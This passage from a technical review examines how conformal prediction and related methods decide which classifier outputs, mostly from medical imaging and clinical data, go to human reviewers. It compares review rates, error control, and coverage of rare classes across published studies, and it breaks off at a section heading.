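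The researchers tested the method retrospectively on two collections of exams from Massachusetts General Hospital. A neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience labelled the smaller collection of 827 exams by hand. For the larger collection of 9,122, software extracted labels from the radiology reports and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. The researchers fitted and calibrated the method on 3,000 exams from the larger collection, then tested it on the other 6,122 and on the 827 hand-labelled exams.

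Their main result is that false positives fell from 233 with an ordinary single threshold to 8 with their system, which abstained on 14% of exams. Both methods had the same target for negative predictive value. False positives fell from 45% to 5% of the scans called abnormal. These percentages imply that the number of scans called abnormal fell from about 520 to about 160, and the number correctly called abnormal fell from about 285 to about 150. Much of the improvement therefore came from making fewer abnormal calls, and many abnormal scans must have moved to another group.

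The 14% is also hard to match to the detailed results. The text gives it for targets of 90% positive predictive value and 95% negative predictive value. At those targets, the same version of the method, which combines slices with logistic regression, abstained on 4.8% of the larger collection's test exams and 8.2% of the smaller collection's. The table compares two versions of the method at those targets with a neuroradiologist's hand-designed rule.

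| Method | Test exams | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed rule | Report labels | 70% | 96% | 14% |
| Triage, logistic | Report labels | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| Triage, simple threshold | Report labels | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% |
| Hand-designed rule | Expert labels | 92% | 94% | 17% |
| Triage, logistic | Expert labels | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
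| Triage, simple threshold | Expert labels | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |

On the exams with report labels, triage's positive predictive value stayed above 90%, while the hand-designed rule's was 70%. The negative predictive value is more worrying because every version of the method missed the 95% target on the 827 expert-labelled exams, with values from 87.3% to 94.2%. This means that between 5.8% and 12.7% of the scans called normal were abnormal.

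Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the labels. Radiology reports sometimes miss an abnormality that a careful expert would find, so too many scans in the calibration data were labeled normal. The method was therefore calibrated to agree with the reports at the chosen rate. Any method in this section would have the same problem, but it matters most for one meant to guarantee safe releases.

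Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a related tool that marks a "Gray Zone" for human review. Researchers there applied it to two cancer screening algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Under the strictest safety requirements, the algorithm with better overall performance metrics was less safe. A hospital choosing a classifier should therefore compare candidates at the error limit it plans to use.

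### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, another form of direct control, picks inputs from a batch while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong picks. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses it to choose which AI-written radiology reports are good enough to use, leaving the uncertain ones to experts. In its chest X-ray test, a report counted as good if it agreed with an expert's report on at least 12 of 14 findings.

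For each new input, the method counts the calibration examples that the model got wrong with a confidence score at least as high as the new input's. It adds one to this count and divides by the number of calibration examples plus one. The result is a p-value, which is small when the model rarely makes mistakes with confidence that high.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many statistical tests at once, then sets the p-value cutoff for accepting an input. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. The system accepts the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

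Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, and the model was wrong on three that scored at least as high as a new patient. The patient's p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004. In a batch of 100 patients with α = 0.05, the system can accept the k patients with the smallest p-values if the k-th smallest is at most 0.0005k. If 20 patients have p-values of 0.010 or less, it can accept all of them, including this one. On average, the model will be wrong about at most one patient in a batch of 100 whose p-value is that low, and one error would be 5% of the 20 accepted.

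The same patient might not qualify in another batch. If only five patients had p-values of 0.004 or less and all the others were far above the cutoff, the fifth-smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0025, and the system would defer this patient. A rule that depends on the rest of the batch suits an overnight worklist better than an emergency department, where clinicians need an answer as each scan arrives. The error limit also applies to the average over batches, so some batches will exceed it.

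Gazin and colleagues use the same procedure with prediction sets. Their method, InfoSP, can take each input's second-largest p-value, select inputs with Benjamini–Hochberg, and rebuild the sets for those inputs at a stricter α. Each selected set then contains at most one class, and the method limits the share of selected sets that are wrong. A system can thus keep the singleton rule and control the errors among the inputs it accepts.

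### StratCP

StratCP uses conformal selection to choose the patients a system acts on and prediction sets for the rest. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, presents it as a layer on top of medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of medical data. StratCP has two stages and an optional third.

In the first stage, StratCP computes a p-value for each patient and possible action, such as assigning a particular diagnosis. It then selects patients for action while limiting the false discovery rate, typically to 5%. If few predictions are reliable enough, it selects few patients or none.

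The second stage builds a prediction set for each deferred patient. Ordinary sets would cover this group less often than intended, because deferred patients are harder to classify than average. Suppose a system's sets cover 95% of all patients and 99% of the 60% it acts on. Coverage among the other 40% is then 89%. StratCP avoids this by applying the same selection rule to the calibration set and calibrating only on the patients the rule would defer. Its coverage guarantee then applies to the deferred group itself.

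*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) tests, on predictions of drug properties, a method with the same kind of guarantee. The method kept its coverage in every setting after researchers selected promising compounds, but ordinary conformal prediction did not.

In the optional stage, StratCP changes the order in which classes enter a set. It uses clinical guidelines to favour classes that belong together, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease or tumours of the same grade. It then recalibrates with the new order, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The resulting set makes the next step clearer to a reviewer.

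Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) reports results for retinal images and brain tumour tissue slides. For diagnosing 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients, with an error rate of 4.8%. Selecting patients whose standard conformal prediction set contained a single diagnosis yielded an average of 97.5, with an error rate of 4.0%. These averages imply that StratCP selected about 22 more patients and made about two more errors, an error rate of roughly 8% among the additional patients. StratCP used more of the 5% error budget, but this doesn't show that it ranked patients better. Standard conformal prediction with a slightly larger α might have closed some of the gap.

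The brain tumour results are stronger evidence for direct error control. One task was to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the IDH genes, which helps determine its type. Among patients selected as having the mutation, 9.6% did not have it when standard conformal prediction made the selection, almost twice the 5% limit. With StratCP, 4.6% did not have it. Another task was to find patients likely to survive at least 18 months. StratCP was right about 95.4% of the patients it selected, compared with 77.7% for a rule based on the model's top prediction. StratCP selected 36.6 patients on average, while a more basic form of conformal selection selected 2.1.

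Jin and colleagues project that diagnosing one aggressive brain tumour from a stained tissue slide alone would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case. They list prospective trials as future work. A companion paper on health records, also titled *Act or Defer*, tests StratCP on tasks such as predicting pancreatic cancer and length of stay. It reports the largest gains for rarer and higher-stakes classes.

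Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, reject low-confidence inputs first and then build prediction sets only for the inputs they accept, instead of using the sets to decide what to reject. The sets are shorter but may still contain two or three classes. This approach is less useful for human review because the reviewer gets no set for the rejected inputs, which are the ones that need review.

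### A separate limit for each class

A limit on the overall error rate can still allow a high error rate in one class. In sleep staging, a classifier labels each 30 seconds of a recording as wakefulness or one of several sleep stages. The light stage N1 is hard to recognise and clinically interesting. With one threshold and an overall error limit of 5%, Lin and colleagues found extremely high error rates for N1 among the recordings the system did not reject.

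SCRIB lets the user set a separate error limit for each class. It gives each class its own probability threshold and outputs a prediction set containing every class whose probability reaches its threshold. It searches for thresholds that produce as few sets with several classes as possible, with a heavy penalty whenever the error rate among singletons exceeds the limit for some true class.

Lin and colleagues compared SCRIB with a single threshold and with classwise calibration, which controls coverage within each class. The error limit was 15% per class for heart rhythms and 10% for the other datasets. The table shows how far the error rates exceeded the limits, in percentage points averaged over classes. All the data came from existing collections.

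| Dataset | Single threshold | Classwise calibration | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Heart rhythms | 46.2 | 21.6 | 0.9 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives, since neither was designed to meet these limits. But it shows that coverage within every class does not control the error rate among that class's singletons, just as overall coverage does not control the accepted error rate. SCRIB aims at the limit without a safety margin, and it exceeded the limit by more on the X-rays, where some classes had few examples. It has a statistical bound, but computing it properly requires another set of labelled data.

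SCRIB limits the share of diseased patients with singletons whom the system calls healthy. But a hospital that releases scans also needs to know what share of its released patients are diseased, which depends on how common the disease is. Conformal triage controls that share directly.

### When each approach fits

Direct error control is the better choice for two-class screening when patients are released without review. The hospital's main concern is how many released patients are ill, and a limit on the negative predictive value controls this without any conversion from α. This requires a calibration set with accurate labels and enough cases near the threshold. With a 1% limit instead of 5%, the binomial bound in the earlier example would require 230 error-free exams instead of 45.

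A confidence threshold makes most sense when review capacity is the constraint. If radiologists can read 300 of 1,000 scans a day, the system can send them the 300 with the lowest top probabilities. By Chow's rule, no other choice of 300 would leave fewer expected mistakes, provided the probabilities rank the scans correctly and all mistakes are equally bad. Conformal prediction adds nothing to that decision. The hospital should still use labelled data to measure the error rate among the scans radiologists don't read.

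Prediction sets are most useful when there are many classes and a reviewer would otherwise have to start from scratch. Unlike conformal selection, they also work on one input at a time. For a system with many classes and human review, StratCP's approach seems sensible. It controls errors directly on the inputs the system handles itself and builds prediction sets for the inputs a person reviews. The singleton rule uses one cut-off for both, and the IDH results show that its error rate can be far from the level the user chose.

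## How many inputs end up with a reviewer?

The review rate is the share of inputs that a person has to look at. The user chooses α, and the review rate follows from it. Among recent studies with a 90% coverage target, the rate ranges from under 6% for plant disease photographs to over 95% for lung cancer patients. Most of the difference probably comes from how well the classifier separates the classes, but α, the score, the number of classes and the calibration set also affect the rate.

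### Separation between the classes

*MRC-Net* (2026) tests a plant disease classifier on three image collections with a coverage target of 90% (α = 0.10). Coverage was close to 90% on all three. On two of them, more than 94% of prediction sets held exactly one class. On the third, a collection of photographs from natural settings, the classifier's top choice was right only 38.9% of the time, and 28.6% of sets held exactly one class. If every other image went to a reviewer, the reviewer would see under 6% of images from each of the first two collections and about 71% from the third.

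A better classifier also sends fewer of the same images to review. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* compares several networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 95% target. Using the score 1 − p, the older network ResNet152 listed more than one class for 46.6% of images, compared with 22.4% for ViT, a stronger network.

The number of classes affects the review rate much more for a bad classifier than for a good one. If the scores are pure noise, the chance that exactly one of K classes stays in the set is K(1 − α)α^(K−1). At α = 0.10, this is 18% with two classes, 2.7% with three and about 0.05% with five. A good classifier rules out most classes, so extra classes add few reviews. With the same score and target, ViT flagged 22.4% of images with 1,000 possible classes, while another network flagged 78.8% of kidney cell images with eight.

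A single input may also need several decisions. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) tested 14 checks for passport photos, such as open eyes and even lighting, on synthetic faces. An uncertain check meant retaking the photo, which takes less work than human review. With classwise calibration at α = 0.10, 10.4% of decisions were uncertain. If uncertainty on each check were independent of the others, about 79% of photos would have at least one uncertain decision.

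Guaranteeing all 14 answers at once is even harder. The standard Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of checks, leaving about 0.007 for each. A finite cut-off then requires at least 139 calibration examples per class. The calibration split had roughly 800 images, each violating at most one check, so a typical check had fewer than 60 violations. This probably explains why the correction required retaking nearly all the photos.

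### Why a stricter α gets expensive

Suppose a two-class classifier handles 10,000 inputs and its probabilities are right. It is 99% sure of 5,000 inputs, 95% sure of 2,000, 85% sure of 1,500, 70% sure of 1,000 and 55% sure of 500. If it answers all of them, it makes 900 mistakes, or 9%, so at α = 0.09 every prediction set can contain just one label. To reach a lower α, the system has to flag inputs, starting with the ones it is least sure of.

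| Inputs flagged | Review rate | Mistakes left | α if flagged sets hold both classes | α if flagged sets are empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 900 | 9% | 9% |
| 55% sure | 5% | 675 | 6.75% | 11.75% |
| 70% sure or less | 15% | 375 | 3.75% | 18.75% |
| 85% sure or less | 30% | 150 | 1.5% | 31.5% |
| 95% sure or less | 50% | 50 | 0.5% | 50.5% |

Flagging the 500 least certain inputs removes 225 mistakes, about one for every two reviews. Flagging the 2,000 inputs in the last row removes only 100, or one for every 20 reviews. The classifier is 99% sure of the remaining inputs, so avoiding each further mistake takes 100 reviews. In general, flagging inputs with a top probability of p₁ takes 1/(1 − p₁) reviews to avoid one mistake. Each mistake avoided therefore adds little to the review rate while the system is flagging doubtful inputs, but much more once only easy ones remain.

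In the last column, a larger α also adds review work because it creates empty sets. At α = 0.1875, 1,500 sets are empty, and those inputs go to a person, just as they do at α = 0.0375. In this simple case, the fewest inputs need review when α equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

*Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found such a turning point in real data. The study used chemicals in spinal fluid to diagnose normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. In a retrospective test, the share of patients with a single diagnosis peaked at α = 0.09, so either a stricter or a looser setting would have sent more patients to a doctor.

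The share of uncertain inputs can rise steeply as the target gets stricter. *What determined match outcomes at the 2026 FIFA World Cup?* predicted results from performance data, and its prediction sets left 11% of matches uncertain at an 85% target, 15% at 90% and 39% at 95%. A strong classifier can use a much stricter target and still flag only a minority of inputs, as in a prostate biopsy study that flagged 22% at 99.9% confidence.

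Some researchers choose α with the review rate in mind. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), on lung cancer treatment, uses 80% coverage because a target of 90–95% would have left too few patients with exactly one answer. Choosing α this way is reasonable if the sets only advise a doctor, but it would be risky if the system acted alone.

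### Calibration data

When the calibration set is small, inputs can go to review even if they are easy to classify. A finite cut-off requires at least nine calibration examples at α = 0.10, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. Classwise calibration requires that many examples for each class.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on archived data from 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. A model predicted death from clinical data, and the system released only patients whose prediction set contained just "survives". Everyone else counted as needing review, including patients whose set contained just "dies". The researchers varied the number of calibration patients and ran 1,000 random splits for each number.

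| Calibration patients | Average deaths among them | Chance of too few deaths for a finite cut-off | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 31 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 95.2% |
| 40 | 9.1 | 39.6% | 88.9% |
| 51 | 11.6 | 8.6% | 84.9% |
| 61 | 13.9 | 1.0% | 85.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to having too few deaths to calibrate with. That explains the top rows of the table better than the bottom rows. With 61 calibration patients, the cut-off was almost always finite, but the system still sent 85% of patients to a clinician. Much of the remaining review is probably needed because the model can't tell the two groups apart well enough.

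When data are scarce, researchers sometimes repeat the calibration on several random splits and combine the resulting sets. How they combine the sets can matter more than α. In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted coronary artery disease in 60 test patients from a public dataset, using 15 splits and α = 0.10.

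| A class stays if it is in | Coverage | Review rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the 15 sets | 100% | 51.7% | 0% |
| most of them | 96.7% | 31.7% | 4.9% |
| all of them | 86.7% | 5.0% | 12.3% |

The review rate differs tenfold between the top and bottom rows, even though the patients, model and α are the same. The error rates are very rough because there are so few patients. For example, the 4.9% in the middle row is two mistakes among 41 patients.

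### Four retrospective tests

*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji and Oyewusi, 2026) used 300 archived recordings of electrical signals from the uterus to predict preterm birth. Of these, 38 were from pregnancies that ended early. With classwise calibration and a 90% target, coverage was 89.7%, but 72.7% of the sets held both outcomes, and only 62.4% of the sets with a single outcome were right.

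The classifier was no better than guessing. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random preterm case above a random full-term one, was 0.493, where guessing gives 0.5. Since both groups have the same spread of scores, classwise calibration should remove "preterm" from the tenth of inputs with the lowest preterm probability and "term" from the tenth with the highest. The other 80% should keep both classes, which is not far from the 72.7% observed. The paper describes the singleton accuracy as 4.9 times the prevalence of preterm birth, which is a flattering comparison. Always predicting "term" would be right 87.3% of the time, although it would never find a preterm birth.

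*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* tests whether combining several methods for handling uncertainty improves predictions of European Court of Human Rights rulings. A program scores each paragraph of a case, formulas combine the scores, and a rule then marks the case "proceed" or "review". In one experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 200 archived cases, half of them violations, with α = 0.10. Adding the formulas raised the share of wrong predictions sent to review from 69% to 87%, and the paper calls the combination safer.

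Adding the formulas also raised the review rate from 49% to 79%. The accepted error rate, meaning the mistakes that escaped review divided by the cases that avoided it, was about 22% with the formulas and 14% without them. Fewer mistakes escaped with the formulas because the system decided far fewer cases itself, but those decisions were less reliable. The results with GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern.

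On all 1,000 cases, with word frequencies instead of a language model, the ordinary prediction sets did little better than chance at choosing cases for review. At the 95% setting, they flagged 70.9% of cases and caught 72.1% of the errors, while flagging the same share at random would catch 70.9% on average. A tuned version with direct error control flagged 86.0% of cases and caught 96.3% of the errors, which is better than chance, but a person still had to read most of the cases.

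*I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) used data from 560,486 past visits to three hospitals' emergency departments. Its model either predicted disposition, meaning where a patient goes after the emergency department, or returned "Don't know". In a random test sample of 56,000 visits, it returned "Don't know" for 4.9% at 60% confidence and for 34.5%, or about 19,300 visits, at 90%. At 90% confidence, sensitivity was 0.88 and specificity 0.99, compared with 0.72 and 0.94 when the model always made a prediction. If the 90% figures describe only the visits that received a prediction, the error rate for those visits was between 1% and 12%, depending on how many belonged to each outcome group.

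The 4.9% is surprisingly low. Ordinary conformal prediction at 60% confidence should miss about 40% of true outcomes, and a model this accurate could miss that many only if many of its prediction sets were empty. Wrong answers and "Don't know" together account for at most about 30% of the visits, so the model probably gave an answer in many cases where the ordinary method would have left the set empty.

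In *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024) used a system to look for bleeding inside the skull in a public collection of 491 head CT scans. They called a scan "definite" if three radiologists agreed about it and "challenging" if they did not. The system flagged 6,837 of 6,856 slices from challenging scans and none of the 1,545 slices from definite ones. The paper calls these slices "cases", and the journal version, *Applying Conformal Prediction to a Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, calls them "sections".

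This clear separation is a poor guide to how much review work a hospital should expect. The system flagged 81% of the test slices because the researchers had filled 82% of the test set with challenging ones. They left out scans without bleeding, which would be common in practice. They also set no coverage target and chose the thresholds that worked best on the definite test slices, the same slices that then produced no flags. The model still made errors on those unflagged slices, missing 153 of 2,105 labelled haemorrhages and raising 187 false alarms.

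### Comparing the review rates

The table lists results that report both the review rate and a measure of the errors among the remaining inputs. All the data come from archives. The table omits conformal triage, which abstained on 14% of head scans, because it does not build prediction sets.

| Task | Source | Test data | Target | Review rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | Adetunji and Oyewusi | 300 recordings | 90% | 72.7% | 37.6% |
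| Human rights rulings, ordinary sets | *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* | 1,000 cases | 90% | 48.0% | 14.6% |
| | | | 95% | 70.9% | 14.1% |
| Human rights rulings, tuned | *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* | 1,000 cases | 90% accuracy | 80.4% | 3.8% |
| | | | 95% accuracy | 86.0% | 3.2% |
| Emergency disposition | Abdulai and colleagues | 56,000 visits | 60% | 4.9% | 5–26% |
| | | | 90% | 34.5% | 1–12% |
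| Bleeding in the skull | Gamble and colleagues | 8,401 slices | none | 81.4% | 7.3% of haemorrhages missed in definite slices |
| Tuberculosis | Kafentzis and Selisios | 1,105 people | 90% | 32% | 16% |
| | | | 95% | 51% | 8% |
| Skin lesions | *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* | archived images | 90% | 67.6% | 2.1% |
| Coronary disease, majority vote | Lin, Hu and colleagues | 60 patients | 90% | 31.7% | 4.9% |
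| Lung cancer survival, classwise | Li and colleagues | 123 patients | 90% | 95.6% | 7.6% |

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (Kafentzis and Selisios, 2026) combines cough recordings with clinical data, and the tuberculosis figures in the table come from its logistic regression model. Raising the target from 90% to 95% would add about 190 reviews per 1,000 people and remove about 70 mistakes, or one for every 2.7 added reviews. That is still fairly few reviews per mistake, because a model with an AUROC of about 0.80 has many doubtful cases left to flag.

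Comparing two targets within one study shows how much review a stricter α adds. Comparisons between studies are much weaker, partly because the studies count review differently. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) reports singletons for 51.0% of images, but its policy applies further reliability checks and accepts only 32.4%. The lung cancer study counts patients with a "dies" singleton as needing review, while the tuberculosis study accepts singletons of either class.

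The error rates also depend on how common each class is. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the human rights cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would be wrong 10.2% of the time. The ordinary prediction sets were wrong on about 14% of the cases they accepted, even after sending half or more of the cases to a person. In the coronary study's dataset, about 46% of the patients had the disease, so a program that always predicted no disease would be wrong about 46% of the time.

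Some of the accepted groups are also very small. The lung cancer system released fewer than three patients per test split on average, so 7.6% is at best a rough estimate of the share of released patients who die within two years.

### What coverage and average set size hide

You can't estimate reviewers' workload from coverage alone. The preterm birth classifier had 89.7% coverage even though it was useless, and the plant disease classifier had about 90% coverage on both easy and hard images.

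Coverage can also look good when the sets contain classes that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares the sets for cervical cell images with the classes that several experts listed. It concludes that checks based on coverage overestimate performance.

Average set size is more informative with two classes. If no set is empty, the review rate is the average size minus one. The tuberculosis sets had an average size of 1.32 at α = 0.10, and 32% of people got both classes. This formula fails when some sets are empty, because an average of 1.00 could then mean that 30% are empty, 30% hold both classes and 40% are singletons, although it could also mean that every set is a singleton if none are empty. For this reason, *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), a paper on models of chemical safety, prefers the singleton rate to the average size.

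Adetunji and Oyewusi recommend reading coverage, the abstention rate and singleton accuracy together, which would expose most of the problems above. Readers also need the classifier's error rate when it answers everything to tell whether the flags catch more errors than random selection would. The error rate for each answer the system acts on, such as "healthy", would help too. Studies should also count empty sets separately and say what happens to them. Comparing systems on a single figure also requires costs for reviews and mistakes, as in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (2026), a benchmark on 15 datasets.

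### Smaller sets and fewer flags

Much research on conformal prediction is about making the sets smaller. With more than two classes, smaller sets may not reduce review at all, because an input whose set shrinks from ten classes to four still goes to a reviewer.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* reports both the average set size and the share of sets with more than one class, with a 95% target. The table gives its results for ImageNet, using the ResNet152 network, and for the eight-class kidney cell images. Empty sets were too rare to matter.

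| Method | ImageNet: average size | ImageNet: flagged | Kidney cells: average size | Kidney cells: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add classes until probabilities reach 0.95 | 45.0 | 46.0% | 3.29 | 86.6% |
| RAPS | 3.2 | 60.3% | 2.84 | 84.4% |
| 1 − p | 2.3 | 46.6% | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| Singleton-optimized score | 2.5 | 37.0% | 2.85 | 63.8% |
| Singletons only | 249.5 | 24.9% | 4.93 | 56.2% |

On ImageNet, RAPS produced sets one-fourteenth the size of those produced by adding up probabilities, but it flagged 60% of images for review rather than 46%. Its penalty on low-ranked classes shortens the longest sets, which can remove some true classes. RAPS then has to make up the lost coverage elsewhere, probably by adding a second class to sets that would otherwise have had only one.

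The last row shows the opposite approach, a score designed only to avoid sets with more than one class. If the top probability is high enough, the set holds only the top class, and otherwise it holds every class. This is a confidence threshold chosen to give 95% coverage. Sets with every class always include the correct one, so the whole 5% of tolerated misses can fall on singletons, which allows more inputs to be singletons. On ImageNet, roughly 75% of images are singletons and about 5% of all images are wrong singletons, so the error rate among accepted images is roughly 5/75, or 6.7%.

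The drawback is that the reviewer gets a list of all 1,000 classes with each flagged image, which is no help. The singleton-optimized score is a compromise between this threshold and the score 1 − p. It makes more sense if reviewers rely on the list, but the threshold in the last row is the better choice if they ignore it. The method can also minimise the share of sets above some other size. For example, a set of two may be acceptable if two employees can each check one candidate class.

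More informative inputs can reduce review by shrinking the prediction sets. When Kafentzis and Selisios added clinical data to the cough recordings, the share of people whose sets contained both classes fell from 44% to 32% at the same 90% target. Singleton sets became more common, and their accuracy rose from 78% to 84%.

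## Are rare and dangerous classes protected?

Overall coverage gives a rare class little protection. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease and α is 0.10. The guarantee allows about 1,000 sets to miss the true class, and all 200 diseased patients can be among them. If their sets contain only "healthy", the hospital sends them all home, and overall coverage is still 90%.

### The floor

The prevalence of a class, π, is the share of all inputs that belong to it. Overall coverage is an average of coverage inside and outside the class, weighted by prevalence:

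overall coverage = π × (coverage within the class) + (1 − π) × (coverage of all other inputs).

Coverage of the other inputs cannot exceed 100%. If overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then

1 − α ≤ π × (coverage within the class) + (1 − π),

and therefore

coverage within the class ≥ 1 − α/π.

Li and colleagues derive this floor in their lung cancer study, where π was 0.228. At α = 0.10, it guarantees only 56% coverage for the patients who died, and it gives no guarantee when π is less than or equal to α.

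| Prevalence | Floor at α = 0.10 | Floor at α = 0.05 | Floor at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 22.8% | 56% | 78% | 96% |
| 10% | none | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | none | none | 50% |

A smaller α raises the minimum coverage guaranteed for each class, but it is an inefficient way to protect just one. To guarantee 90% coverage for a disease with 2% prevalence, the hospital would need α = 0.002. A finite cut-off would then require at least 499 calibration examples, and a large share of healthy patients would probably go to review as well.

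### How close real systems come to the floor

The floor is a worst case, but a system with one cut-off for all classes can end up near it. Most of its calibration scores come from the common class. Classifiers seldom give a rare class a high probability, even when it is correct, so rare examples tend to have high nonconformity scores. A cut-off that suits the common class then leaves the correct label out of the prediction set for many rare examples.

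Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this on four public collections of molecules used in drug research. They trained a random forest on each, set a 90% target and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table compares pooled calibration, which uses one cut-off for all classes, with classwise calibration, which computes a cut-off for each class. The floors follow from the number of molecules in each class.

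| Task | Share in rarer class | Floor | Rare-class coverage, pooled | Rare-class coverage, classwise | Average set size, pooled | Average set size, classwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Entry into the brain | 23% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | none | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

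On the stress response task, pooled coverage of the rare class was within a point of the floor, so nearly all the tolerated misses fell on that class. On the brain task, coverage was 90.2% overall and 98.1% for the common class, which is 7.9 points above the average. Overall coverage is a weighted average, and there were 3.26 common molecules for every rare one, so coverage of the rare class had to be about 3.26 × 7.9, or 26 points, below the average. A small surplus for the common class can therefore mean a large shortfall for the rare one, even when overall coverage looks fine.

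A neural network that takes molecular structure as input did no better on the brain task, with 63.3% coverage of the rare class. I would not rely on the exact figure of 4.2%, because the toxicity test splits had only about 28 toxic molecules each and the authors work at a preparatory school. The general pattern is much better supported. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, the benchmark on 15 datasets, classwise calibration raised rare-class coverage by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

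Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on archived photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. They used adaptive prediction sets, whose score is designed to treat hard inputs better, but this did not prevent the shortfall.

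### Classwise calibration

Classwise calibration changes only how the system computes and applies the cut-off:

1. Sort the calibration examples by their true class.
2. Compute a cut-off within each class, using the same formula as before.
3. For a new input, compare the score of each candidate class with that class's own cut-off, and keep the classes that pass.

The system tests each class in turn, so it can build the set without the new input's true class. The earlier ranking argument now applies within each class. A new diseased patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of diseased patients, so the sets for diseased patients include "diseased" at least 1 − α of the time.

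Suppose the cut-off is 0.95 for "diseased" and 0.30 for "healthy", so "diseased" stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.05, and "healthy" stays if its probability is at least 0.70. A patient with a 0.08 probability of disease gets both classes and sees a clinician. With a shared cut-off of 0.40, the same patient's set would contain only "healthy", and the hospital would release them.

If a hospital releases only patients whose prediction sets contain just "healthy", classwise calibration ensures that it releases at most α of diseased patients on average, because it releases a diseased patient only when their set omits "diseased". The hospital can also choose a different α for each class, such as 0.01 for "diseased" and 0.10 for "healthy", because each class's cut-off depends only on that class's examples.

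α limits the average share of diseased patients that the system releases. The share of released patients who are diseased also depends on how common the disease is. If 200 of 10,000 patients are diseased and α is 0.10, the system releases up to 20 of them on average. If it releases 5,000 patients in total, those 20 make up 0.4%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were diseased, the same α would allow up to 200 among 5,000 released patients, or 4%.

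Better protection usually means more review. In the molecule tests, classwise calibration raised the average set size for trial toxicity from 0.99 to 1.75. With two classes, an average of 1.75 means at least 75% of sets contained both. On the enzyme task, where the classes were nearly balanced, the average set size did not change.

### How many labelled cases it takes

A class with at most ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 calibration examples has no finite cut-off, so every prediction set includes it. If that class is "diseased", no set can contain only "healthy", so the system can't release any patients and a clinician has to see them all. If it is "healthy", the system can still release patients, but no set can contain only "diseased".

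The table gives the smallest workable number of positive cases and the average number of patients a hospital would have to label to find them.

| α | Positives needed | Patients at 20% prevalence | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 45 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 95 | 950 | 9,500 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 495 | 4,950 | 49,500 |

At 2% prevalence, 4,950 patients contain 99 positives on average, so almost half of such samples would contain fewer than 99. A hospital that wants a 90% chance of finding 99 would need about 5,600 patients. It can save labelling work by adding known positives from its archive, since the guarantee for "diseased" does not depend on how common the disease is in the calibration set. But the archived patients must resemble the new ones. If they are mostly severe, easily classified cases, the cut-off will be too strict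 for early disease.

The minimum number also gives an unreliable cut-off, because the cut-off is just the highest score in the class. With nine positives and α = 0.10, coverage within the class averages 90% over possible calibration sets, but about 13% of those sets would give coverage below 80%. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with many extra labels should use them to improve the classifier instead.

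### The lung cancer audit

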